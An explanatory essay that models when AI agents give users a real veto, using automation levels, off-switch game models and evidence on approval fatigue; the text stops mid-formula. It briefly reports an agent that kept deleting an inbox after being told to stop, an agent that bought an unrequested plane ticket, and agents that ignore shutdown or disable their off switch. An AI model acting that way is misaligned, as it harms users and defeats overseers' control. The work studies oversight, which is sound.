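# AI agents that announce an action without giving the user a real veto

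## What counts as an announcement and what counts as a veto

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf by taking actions in software or in the world, such as booking a table, moving files, sending email or changing code. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, calls a system more agentic the better it can pursue complex goals "with limited direct supervision". Since the user no longer carries out the steps, someone has to decide how much the user learns about each one and whether they can stop it.

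An announcement is a message that describes what the agent will do or has done, without making the action depend on the user's answer. A veto is a refusal by the user that prevents or halts the action. A product can announce actions without offering a veto, or it can offer a nominal veto, a formal right to refuse that users can rarely exercise effectively. The difference matters for any claim that a person oversees the agent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and has "the ability to intervene if necessary". Someone who only receives messages can monitor the agent and perhaps evaluate its decisions, but cannot intervene.

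### One cancellation, five arrangements

Suppose a user asks an assistant to fit a client call into a full week. The assistant finds no gap, decides to give up a restaurant booking, and writes, "I am cancelling your Thursday booking to free the slot." Whether this message gives the user a chance to stop the cancellation depends on the software the assistant runs in.

The assistant could also cancel the reservation without telling the user. The agent then decides alone, whether the user is at a desk or on a plane, and the user learns only at the restaurant that the table is gone. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), gives a milder example from his own experience. He was trying to answer urgent email when his computer stopped displaying what he typed. He moved to another machine, and about ten minutes later he found that the first one had apparently been updating its software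 without asking or informing him.

If the assistant acts first and tells the user afterwards, the assistant has still made the decision, and the user can only try to repair the result. A user who was away finds a message saying the table has been cancelled. That may be good enough when the result is easy to repair. Shavit and colleagues hold that actions a user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. In a help article for the automation product Magical, Sam B. recommends acting first where mistakes are recoverable, and suggests asking, "If we catch a mistake within 24 hours, is that fast enough?" It probably isn't fast enough for a table at a popular restaurant on a Thursday.

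An agent that announces an action as it carries it out gives the user no say in the decision. For example, if the agent cancels a booking and sends the message about it in the same second, a user who is away from the screen comes back to the same result as if the agent had cancelled first and sent the message afterward.

An agent may also announce an action and then take it unless the user objects. For example, it might announce a cancellation, wait ten minutes, and go ahead if it hears nothing. Those ten minutes are the veto window, which is the time between an announcement and the last moment at which a refusal still works. A user who is present can object and stop the cancellation, but if the user is in a meeting and misses the announcement, the agent makes the decision.

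Finally, the assistant can send an approval request and act only if the user says yes. If the user is away, they keep the booking and do not get the slot. For bulk deletions in the to-do application Todoist, the automation pauses before the deletion and offers choices such as "Delete" and "Cancel", as Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* explains. The wait can have a time limit. In the content-management system Brightspot, the step fails if nobody answers the request within a set number of hours.

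An agent's silence rule is what it does when the user doesn't answer. Users can't infer this rule from a time limit or from the wording of a message. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) describes a tool for sorting documents into topics that proposes merging or splitting groups and gives the user some time to accept or decline. The tool carries out the proposal if the user clicks "accept", so the deadline is part of an approval request. Another tool could show the same proposal and deadline but go ahead if the user hasn't answered when time runs out. Similarly, the message "I am cancelling your Thursday booking" could come from an agent that has already sent the cancellation or from one that will wait ten minutes before sending it.

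### The levels-of-automation scale

Engineers were classifying machines this way long before AI agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in 2000, and it is still in use. The wording below comes from Sheridan's simplified 1992 version, as reprinted in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), except for level 6.5, which comes from Inagaki's 2017 lecture slides.

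| Arrangement | Level | Wording: the computer ... |
|---|---|---|
| Act silently | 8 to 10 | (level 10) "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human" |
| Act and then tell | 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs humans" |
| Tell and act at once | 6.5 | "executes automatically after telling the human what it is going to do" |
| Tell and act unless stopped | 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" |
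| Ask and wait for a yes | 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" |

At level 8 the computer informs the human only when asked, so an activity log that is available to the user but never sent belongs there. Below level 5 the computer suggests an action at most.

None of the original ten levels had the computer act and tell the human at the same time. Inagaki, Itoh and Moray added such a level in 1998. One of Inagaki's examples is the Japanese train protection system ATS-P, which sounds an alarm and applies the emergency brake together when a train is about to run past a stop signal. By contrast, when an Airbus A350 suddenly loses cabin pressure, its computer warns the pilots, counts down from ten, and starts an emergency descent at zero unless a pilot cancels the alarm or takes manual control. That is level 6, and the countdown delays the descent by about ten seconds. A countdown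 is too slow when two or three seconds decide whether a train crashes, so the designers of the train brake gave up the veto. They kept the announcement, which at least tells the driver what has happened. An agent that cancels a restaurant booking and announces it in the same second uses the design of an emergency brake, even though a ten-minute delay would usually do no harm.

Whether level 6 leaves the human in charge is disputed. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki says that the human keeps final authority up to level 5, and that designs from level 6 upwards break the principle that a person should have the last word. Campaigners against autonomous weapons are stricter. In *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) adapts the scale to five levels, including one where a human must approve an attack and, next to it, one where a human has "restricted time to veto".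 Sharkey's ideal is a human who deliberates about the target before starting any attack, so merely approving the machine's choice already falls short. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), calls the veto level unacceptable because a short window would "leave no room for doubt or deliberation". It cites the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, as an example of the errors that fast vetoes cause. The stakes are much higher than with a dinner, but the mechanism it describes, in which people under time pressure suppress their doubts and go along with the machine, does not depend on the stakes.

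Acting without waiting for approval can be justified when delay is dangerous. Some combat aircraft carry a system that gives the pilot a "pull-up" warning when a collision with the ground is near, and flies the escape manoeuvre itself if the pilot does not respond. Requiring approval would defeat the system's purpose. Inagaki also reports a computer simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant, run at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the sequence of tasks, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. Level 5, which asks first, was best on neither measure. I would not apply that result directly to personal assistants, because it depends on the automated step being right and delay being the danger. A pilot who ignores a pull-up warning may well be in trouble, but a user who ignores a message about a booking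 is more likely to be busy.

A single number is in any case too coarse to describe a whole agent. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rated four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An assistant can search the calendar without telling anyone and still wait for approval before it cancels anything. Ben Shneiderman goes further in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and calls the scale "mind-limiting", because a single line implies that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and aims for a high level of both. One example is a standing refusal, which the user sets once to block every later action of a given kind. The rule "Never cancel anything that involves other people" would have saved the Thursday booking without any messages.

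### Unwanted actions

A veto is useful only against actions the user does not want. From here on, "unwanted" actions are those the user forbade, those the user would refuse if asked, and harmful or unwelcome side effects that nobody discussed.

The Thursday booking can go wrong in each of these ways. The user may have told the assistant to leave evenings alone, in which case software could in principle check the action against that instruction without asking. The user may have given no such instruction but care a good deal about the dinner, which the assistant can find out only by asking or guessing well. Or the user may be glad to skip the dinner but not want to lose the deposit or have the restaurant's system email four guests. A notice that mentions only the cancellation gives no warning of either.

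Shavit and colleagues describe a more expensive mistake. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys a plane ticket to Japan. No one had thought to forbid buying plane tickets, and the user notices the purchase only when it is too late for a refund.

"Would refuse if asked" means that the user would refuse if fully informed. People sometimes hastily refuse things they would have wanted if they had understood them, and such a refusal is a false veto. The definition covers only the user's wishes. A user may approve an action that injures someone else, and the user's veto does not protect that person.

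### Notice and consent

The longest experience with announcements of this kind comes from privacy law. Under notice and consent, an organisation may do something once it has told people about it and they have agreed or not objected. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, concerned about computerised records, proposed a code of fair information practices. The code ruled out secret record systems and called for ways for people to learn what a record held about them and to prevent its use for a new purpose without their consent. The OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980 spread similar principles internationally, and in 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission listed notice and choice first among its principles for websites. The approach is attractive because a regulator need not decide which uses of data are acceptable if each person can decide for themselves.

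The approach assumes that people read the notice, that they have a real alternative, and that their answer reflects a decision. All three assumptions often fail. Many notices go unread. Terms are take-it-or-leave-it, so refusing means going without the service. And where an organisation treats inaction as agreement, or makes one button much easier to press than the other, many people who never formed a view end up with the default.

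An agent's announcement has much the same structure as a privacy notice. The party that knows more about the action describes it, chooses when to send the description, and decides what happens if the user doesn't respond. But a website that collects data often benefits when visitors accept its notice without reading it closely, whereas an agent is meant to serve the person it notifies, so there should be less reason to obscure the important part. Agents may also ask for attention far more often, since a privacy notice typically appears once per service and an agent may act many times an hour. Shavit and colleagues point out that a user who must approve many decisions has less time to consider each one. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, add that an agent may act faster than any human could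 review. Evidence from consent banners may therefore overstate the motive to obscure an agent's announcements and understate how hard it is for users to give each one enough attention.

### Five conditions for stopping an unwanted action

A notice stops an unwanted action only if the user sees it, understands it, can bear the consequences of refusing, and answers in time, and the agent then obeys. The action goes through if any one of these conditions fails, so the chance of stopping it is the product of the chances of meeting each condition.

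Parts of this list appear in work on human control of machines. Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, observe that people must be aware of an opportunity to step in and understand that it is one. A user who reads the sentence about Thursday as a report of a finished action will not try to stop it. According to guidance from the University of York, people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. Jenkins and colleagues reject the idea that having a human "nominally" in the loop is oversight. They say the person needs the causal power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures to follow.

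These requirements do not cover what the user loses by refusing, perhaps because much of the work on human control has professional operators in mind, who seldom bear the loss from an override themselves. This consideration comes from experience with consent. If stopping the cancellation of a dinner means that the assistant abandons the whole week's schedule, the user may let the dinner be cancelled, even after seeing and understanding everything in time to object.

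A real veto requires the agent to obey it, a condition that is rarely tested so immediately with a privacy notice. A user can press "stop" within the allowed time and still lose a restaurant reservation if the agent has already sent the cancellation or if it ignores the command. The agent OpenClaw, for example, kept deleting a user's inbox after she had told it to stop.

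## How much a veto is worth compared with an announcement

The agent does not know whether cancelling the Thursday booking will suit the user or upset them. If it knew, it could avoid unwanted cancellations without asking. A veto is valuable to the extent that the user can tell good actions from bad ones better than the agent can. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this idea. The paper is about machines that stop people from switching them off, but the model also applies to an assistant that either announces an action or waits for an answer.

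### The Off-Switch Game

The game's two players, a robot and a human, correspond to the agent and the user. The agent is considering one action and moves first. It can act at once, tell the user what it proposes to do and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the user either lets the action go ahead or switches the agent off.

Let U be the value of the action to the user, with doing nothing worth zero. U is positive if the user wants the action and negative if they don't. The user knows U, but the agent knows only how likely each value is. Both want the user to do as well as possible.

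| Agent's move | Result if the user would allow the action | Result if the user would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Tell the user and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

An announcement without a veto belongs in the top row, with silent action. The user knows more after reading it, but unless they can undo the action, the result is U whatever they think of the message.

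Acting at once is worth E[U] on average, where E means the average over all the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A user who knows U and answers accordingly gets U when it is positive and zero when it is negative, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from a perfect veto over an announcement is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − E[U] = E[max(−U, 0)].

A perfect veto improves on an announcement only when the user doesn't want the action, in which case it prevents all the harm. Its added value is therefore the probability that the action is unwanted multiplied by the average harm when it is.

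An agent could also avoid all harm by never acting, which is worth zero. A perfect veto beats that policy by E[max(U, 0)], the expected benefit of the wanted actions that the agent would otherwise never take. Neither gain can be negative, so an agent that serves a rational, fully informed user never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad. The user's answer is information about whether U is positive, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result with a standard one in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision worse on average.

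The result depends on the user's answer being related to U. If the user refuses at random, waiting yields a fraction of E[U], which is never more than the agent could get by either acting immediately or doing nothing, whichever is better.

### A worked example with imperfect users

Suppose an assistant's action has a 0.9 probability of freeing a useful slot, worth +10, and a 0.1 probability of cancelling a very important dinner, worth −200.

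If 90 percent of users welcome an action and gain 10 each, and the other 10 percent lose 200 each, then announcing the action and taking it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 9 − 20 = −11 per user on average. A perfect veto keeps the 9 and avoids the 20, so it is worth +9, which is 20 better than the announcement and 9 better than never acting. A developer who counts only how often users are satisfied would see a 90 percent success rate and leave the agent as it is, even though the announced action does harm on average.

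Real users make mistakes in both directions. Let q be the catch rate, the share of unwanted actions that the user stops. Let f be the false-veto rate, the share of wanted actions that the user refuses, and let c be the cost of each notice in interruption and delay. The veto is then worth

9(1 − f) − 20(1 − q) − c.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, proved the general form of this expression without the cost term. (Their theorem as printed has the wrong probability in its last term, but the proof has the right one.)

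If false vetoes and notices have no downside, the expression reduces to 20q − 11, which is positive only when q exceeds 0.55. A user who stops fewer than 55 percent of the unwanted actions would do better to forbid the agent from taking that kind of action. For comparison, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous coding commands and an automatic check caught 89 percent.

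| Catch rate q | Value of the veto | Gain over announcing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11 | 0 |
| 0.136 | −8.28 | 2.72 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 11 |
| 0.89 | +6.80 | 17.80 |
| 1 | +9 | 20 |

When q is 13.6 percent, the veto is still better than a bare announcement, but the user loses 8.28 per action compared with not using the agent for this. At 89 percent, the agent is worth using. The example is about a dinner and the rates are about code, so the figures only illustrate how much the result depends on q.

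Other measurements lie close to the break-even point. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40.3, 46.1 or 66.8 percent of permission prompts for actions that went beyond what they had asked for, depending on which of three permission schemes they used. They therefore caught about 60, 54 or 33 percent of these actions, which would make the veto in the example worth about +0.9, −0.2 or −4.4. The participants who approved the most had written their own permission policies and saw prompts only for the actions those policies sent to them, so the comparison does not prove that writing a policy made anyone more careless.

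If q and f are both zero, the veto is nominal and the expression gives −11 − c. This is slightly worse than acting silently because it also interrupts the user. A bare announcement interrupts the user too, so −11 slightly overstates its value.

Vetoing good actions by mistake matters more when harm is rare. If the action is worth −200 only once in a hundred times, the expected benefit is 9.9 and the expected harm is 2, so acting is worth 7.9 and a veto can add at most 2. Even if the notices place no burden on the user, someone who catches 13.6 percent of the bad actions is worse off with a veto if they refuse more than about 3 percent of the good ones. With a catch rate of 89 percent, that threshold rises to about 18 percent.

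### What goes into the catch rate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did consider users who make mistakes. They assumed that a user allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the user and a larger β means a more erratic user. Under this assumption, users err mostly when little is at stake. With β = 10, the user in the example would refuse about 27 percent of the good actions and would practically never allow the action worth −200.

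Anthropic's testers do not fit this model at any value of β. For a harmful action, the formula always gives a probability of refusal above one half, even for the most erratic user. The testers refused far less often than that, on commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. The most likely explanation is that the testers made errors of attention, while the model covers errors of judgement. A person who approves every prompt out of habit isn't weighing U at all. For approval prompts it is safer to measure q and f separately, as the formula of Wängberg and colleagues allows.

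The catch rate can be broken down further, into one probability for each of the five conditions for stopping an unwanted action:

q = P(sees) × P(understands, given sees) × P(can afford to refuse, given both) × P(answers in time, given all three) × P(agent obeys, given a timely refusal).

If each of these probabilities is 0.9, the catch rate is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, which is just above the break-even point. If one probability falls to 0.2 and the others stay at 0.9, the catch rate is 0.13 and the veto is worth −8.4. Making the other four steps perfect would raise the catch rate only to 0.2, while raising the weak step back to 0.9 would bring it to 0.59. A developer who rewrites a notice in plainer language therefore gains very little if most users never open it.

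Each probability applies only to unwanted actions and to users who got through the earlier steps. A test in which volunteers read a notice carefully does not measure the second factor, because in ordinary use people may read the notice between meetings. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the action goes ahead if the user doesn't respond. If the agent instead waits for a yes, a user who never sees the request blocks both good and bad actions, which raises both q and f.

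Counting caught actions can also mislead. Suppose that nine of ten unwanted actions would each do 10 units of harm and the tenth would do 1,000. A user who catches only the nine small ones catches 90 percent of the actions but avoids about 8 percent of the harm. The q in the formula therefore has to be the share of harm avoided, which equals the share of actions caught only if users catch large and small harms equally often.

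### When each side knows something the other does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the user knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and found that waiting is not always best, even when the user is perfectly rational and the agent shares the user's goals.

Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth zero:

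| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission but doesn't say what kind of code it has. A user with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, an average of −1, and refuses, which is worth 0. A user with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5, an average of +2, and agrees. Since each version is equally likely, the policy is worth +1 on average.

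The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Running legacy code yields +3 or −1. With modern code, the user of version 1.0 refuses and gets 0, while the user of version 2.0 agrees and gets +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 7/4. This removes the user's veto over legacy code, where the worst outcome is −1, but it lets the user infer from any request that the code is modern, and so know what they are agreeing to.

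Always running the code without asking would be worth only 1/2. If the assistant instead asks every time and states which kind of code it has, the user can accept the cases worth +3 and +5 and refuse the rest. This is worth 2, the best possible result, and the user keeps the veto in every case. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can tell the user everything it has observed, at least one optimal policy is to always wait for the user's decision. If the user can instead tell the agent everything they have observed, the agent can safely decide alone. In the example, the assistant could ask for the version number at the start and would then need no approval.

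Partly improving the user's information can make an agent wait for approval less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, Garber and colleagues let the user see the full version number instead of only its first digit. The best achievable value rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant waits less often because it now runs one kind of code without asking. In another example, adding a single message to the agent's vocabulary turns an agent that always waits into one that hardly ever does. Better information lets the two players coordinate in new ways, and the best of these may involve more or less waiting. The results assume that the players are rational, that there is a single decision, and that answering takes the user no time or effort, so they do not predict how people will behave. They show, however, that an approval request reading "Run the script?" can be worth much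 less than one that identifies the script.

### When asking has a cost

In practice, getting an answer takes effort, and *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes this in its model. At each step, the agent either plays, meaning it acts alone, or asks, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. The human can replace or stop the agent's proposed action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. In the other three combinations, the action goes through. Both players lose points when the agent asks and when the human oversees, and they lose many more when an unsafe action goes through.

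One test is a grid world in which lava has appeared on the agent's usual route. The penalty is 0.1 for asking, 0.1 for overseeing and 50 for stepping into lava. If oversight always prevents the accident, asking is worthwhile on a single step when the risk exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4 percent. During training, the violation rate fell from about 15 percent to zero, while the rate at which the two players intervened fell from about half the time to 28.2 percent of the time. The simulated human did not know where the agent was heading and picked a random move that avoided the lava, so an overseer who recognises danger can help without having a better plan.

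Overman and Bayati also trained language models on 114 office and household scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and tested them on 30 held-out scenarios. The agent learned to ask at 99.4 percent of risky points and 3.9 percent of safe ones. This scores better than always asking, which wastes attention, or never asking, which lets accidents happen. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn where to ask. However, a language model played the human, and the rules guaranteed a safe step whenever the agent asked and the human oversaw, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tired person would catch anything when asked.

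*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses the same four combinations but gives each side private knowledge. In one example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the floor operator cannot see. The grasp is worth −840 to this operator if the bracket fails, and would be worth +430 on a sound shelf. The robot doesn't know how much the operator cares about safety and puts the chance that they would want to stop the grasp at one half. Asking carries a penalty of 100.

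Once the robot knows about the bracket, asking always costs 100 and has a one-half chance of saving 840. Asking is worthwhile whenever the probability that the operator would refuse exceeds 100/840, or about 12 percent. In general, the threshold is the cost of asking divided by the difference between the harm avoided and the cost of overseeing. The threshold doesn't depend on how often brackets fail, because the robot asks only when it has seen the danger.

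This assumes that the operator understands the question as a warning. Before any message arrives, they put the chance of a dangerous shelf at 30 percent, so the grasp looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If they take the question for a routine one, they will approve. A robot that foresees this does not ask, which saves the 100, and the stack falls. An operator who does not treat the question as a warning would step in only if they already put the danger above 34 percent. Operators can eventually learn from the toppled stacks, but only after the damage is done. Tong recommends making requests credible, or scarce enough to be informative. When an agent asks before every trivial step, each extra request takes up the operator's attention and makes the next one less of a warning.

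The best policy can change completely with the penalty assigned to asking a question. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) models a robot that has dropped or failed to find an object and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, and a wrong one carries 10 more. The person gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, an unhelpful one 15 percent and a wrong one 5 percent. If the penalty for asking is 1, the robot should ask unless its own diagnosis is right at least 82 percent of the time. The threshold falls to 59 percent at a penalty of 3 and 24 percent at 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the penalty for sending a message also affects the best strategy.

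A single figure for c is a simplification when several agents share one user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate penalties to interrupting the person, the time they spend answering, and the time a task stays unfinished. Each agent is missing a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date, and can either search old records for it or ask. One agent's question may hold up a more urgent question from another, so no ranking based on each agent separately gives the best order. An agent with other work may also do better to ask early, because it can continue while it waits. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took account of how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced the total penalty by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three standard rules. These agents request information rather than approval, but approval requests compete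 for the same attention. For a booking assistant that can plan the rest of the week while it waits, c is much smaller than for one that has to stop working.

### When the agent misjudges the action

In all these models the agent decides whether to wait, so the user gets a veto only if the agent thinks one is worthwhile. The more certain the agent is, the less reason it has to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent certain of U has no reason to defer to a user who ever makes mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch, and this is sensible when the car really does know better.

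An overconfident agent applies the same reasoning where it does not hold. Suppose the agent believes the −200 outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance, when the real chance is one in ten. By its own estimate, a perfect veto would save 0.2. If giving notice lowers the value by 0.5, the agent will act without waiting, and the user will end up with −11 on average instead of +8.5. Making agents extremely unsure of themselves would not solve this, because they would then ask about everything or do nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers need to represent the agent's uncertainty accurately.

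*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) works through a worse case. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the Off-Switch Game, an agent learns what a person wants by observing them. In the paper's example, a programming error gives the agent a wrong model of the human's preferences, and in 5 percent of cases it ignores a recommendation to shut down, resulting in a loss of 50. Those cases lower the expected value by 2.5. The game can yield at most 2, so the human loses on average however well they play.

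Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with other ways of finding out what the user wants might disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this condition alongside calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational human. An office assistant, for example, might read old email to guess whether the dinner matters. A good guess saves the user a question, but if the guess is bad, the user has no chance to stop the action.

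Pathak and Krishna's evidence on how well agents judge themselves is discouraging. They tested six open vision-language models of 7 to 16 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether their diagnoses were correct, and a fourfold change in the cost of a question did not affect how often they asked. Larger models may well do better, but Pathak and Krishna recommend deciding when to ask from measured accuracy and stated costs. That advice suits approval requests too. A developer can measure how often users reverse a certain kind of cancellation and, if they do so often, require approval for that kind, however confident the agent is.

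### When an announcement loses nothing

A veto improves on an announcement by q times the expected harm, minus f times the expected benefit, minus c. If this total is zero or less, an announcement is at least as good as a veto.

A veto can be worth less than the interruption it requires when the user almost certainly wants the action. If the chance of a −200 outcome really is one in a thousand, the expected harm is 0.2, and even a perfect veto isn't worth an interruption that does 0.5 of harm. The decision also depends on how bad the outcome could be. At the same odds, an outcome of −200,000 would have an expected harm of 200, and the user should get the veto.

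An announcement is also worth as much as a veto when the user knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. Garber and colleagues prove that, in this case, at least one optimal policy has the agent never wait. For example, the user has nothing to add when an assistant picks between two identical download servers. Decisions about a person's own life are seldom like this. An agent can have read every email about the Thursday dinner and still not know that one of the guests is leaving the country on Friday, or how much that matters to the user.

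The proof also requires the agent to use what it knows only for the user's benefit. If the assistant's developer earns a commission when users switch to a partner restaurant, the agent may cancel the booking even when it knows the user would rather keep it. The user then needs a veto even if they know less than the agent about everything else.

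## Whether users read the notice

The first factor in the catch rate is the probability that the user reads the notice of an unwanted action. A user can dismiss a message without reading it. Researchers measured how often this happens with privacy policies and browser warnings long before they could measure it with agents.

### Policies that hardly anyone opens

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, had 543 people sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Using a "quick join" button, 74 percent accepted the privacy policy without opening it. The policy would take an average adult 29 to 32 minutes to read, but the people who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it, enough to read about 4 percent of the text. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

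The terms contained clauses that should have stopped any reader. They allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and they required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98 percent of participants missed these clauses, and 93 percent accepted the terms. Those who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted. Reading the terms may have made them refuse, or suspicious people may both read more and refuse more.

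Age and experience do not seem to make people much more likely to read the notice. In *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022), 500 people aged 50 or over went through the same sign-up, and 77.6 percent accepted the privacy policy without opening it. This time the terms required a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83.4 percent agreed.

It would be unfair to call users careless for not reading notices, because reading them takes so long. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor counted the words in the policies of 75 popular websites and found a median of about 2,500, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would therefore take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people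 spent about 72 minutes a day online. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its inputs yield 244.) Skimming each policy for one piece of information would still take 154 hours a year.

An agent's announcement is far shorter. A 30-word message takes about seven seconds to read at the same speed, so a user who received 200 of them in a day could read them all in under half an hour. Length is therefore a poor explanation for why users ignore announcements. Reading a long policy or a stream of short notices seldom changes what the reader does. If 199 of the 200 messages describe something the user wanted anyway, the user learns that skipping them is nearly always harmless, and so also skips the one that describes an unwanted action.

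### How people stop noticing warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. It is hard to observe in ordinary life because someone who ignores a warning may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and disagreed.

Between April and July 2013, Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox recorded how users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. In both browsers, users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites, but they clicked through 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. The most common certificate fault caused 56 percent of these certificate warnings, and users overrode 82 percent of those, typically in under two seconds. Expired certificates caused only 18 percent of the certificate warnings, and users overrode 57 percent of those, typically taking about a second longer.

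Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would reasonable judgment. Many certificate warnings came from badly configured websites rather than attackers, so a user who saw the same false alarm every week had reason to dismiss it quickly. The figures for malicious sites suggest that people don't ignore all warnings, and that they can keep heeding one that is rare and usually correct.

Brain scans give more direct evidence that habituation plays a part. Anderson, Vance and colleagues repeatedly showed people images of security warnings and found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply. They attributed this to the way the brain works, not to laziness or carelessness. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found a large drop by the second viewing of a warning. On the usual account, the brain compares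 each new image with its memory of the last one and, if they match, relies on the memory. A user shown a tenth identical approval box may therefore be relying on a memory of the first.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed the brain scans with a field experiment, because less activity in the visual cortex does not prove that people make worse decisions. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps every weekday on their own Android phones, using an app store they believed was unconnected to the researchers. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on those four permissions and knew they could lose course credit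 if they broke the rule too often.

Participants rejected 87 percent of the risky apps at first and 64 percent by the end. They knew exactly what to look for and had some reason to look, since the phones were theirs. They also saw fewer than five warnings a day, while a coding agent can produce that many in a minute.

Vance and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that closely resembles supervising an agent. Participants clicked through the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and then its contents changed. Only 14 percent recognised the change immediately.

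Some designs slow the decline. About half the students in the app-store experiment saw a warning that changed its look each time, for example by adding a symbol, changing colour or flipping into view. Each further exposure lowered the odds that a student would reject a risky app by about 2.7 percent with the ordinary warning and about 1.2 percent with the changing one. In an earlier five-day scanner study, reported in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), the changing design kept its advantage throughout. Shuffling the positions of the buttons has also made people less likely to ignore warnings in risky situations.

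People also responded more strongly to a warning after a day without it, but not enough to offset the overall decline. None of these remedies changes the number of messages. If an agent makes its 200 daily announcements in 16 different styles, the user may look at more of them, but most of the additional messages they look at will not have needed their attention.

### Approving an agent's commands

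Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many similar requests for approval. The largest body of evidence on it comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent.

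Anthropic takes so high a rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, while conceding that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. The concession matters a good deal. Let p be the share of prompts that concern unwanted actions. The share of prompts that users refuse is then

pq + (1 − p)f,

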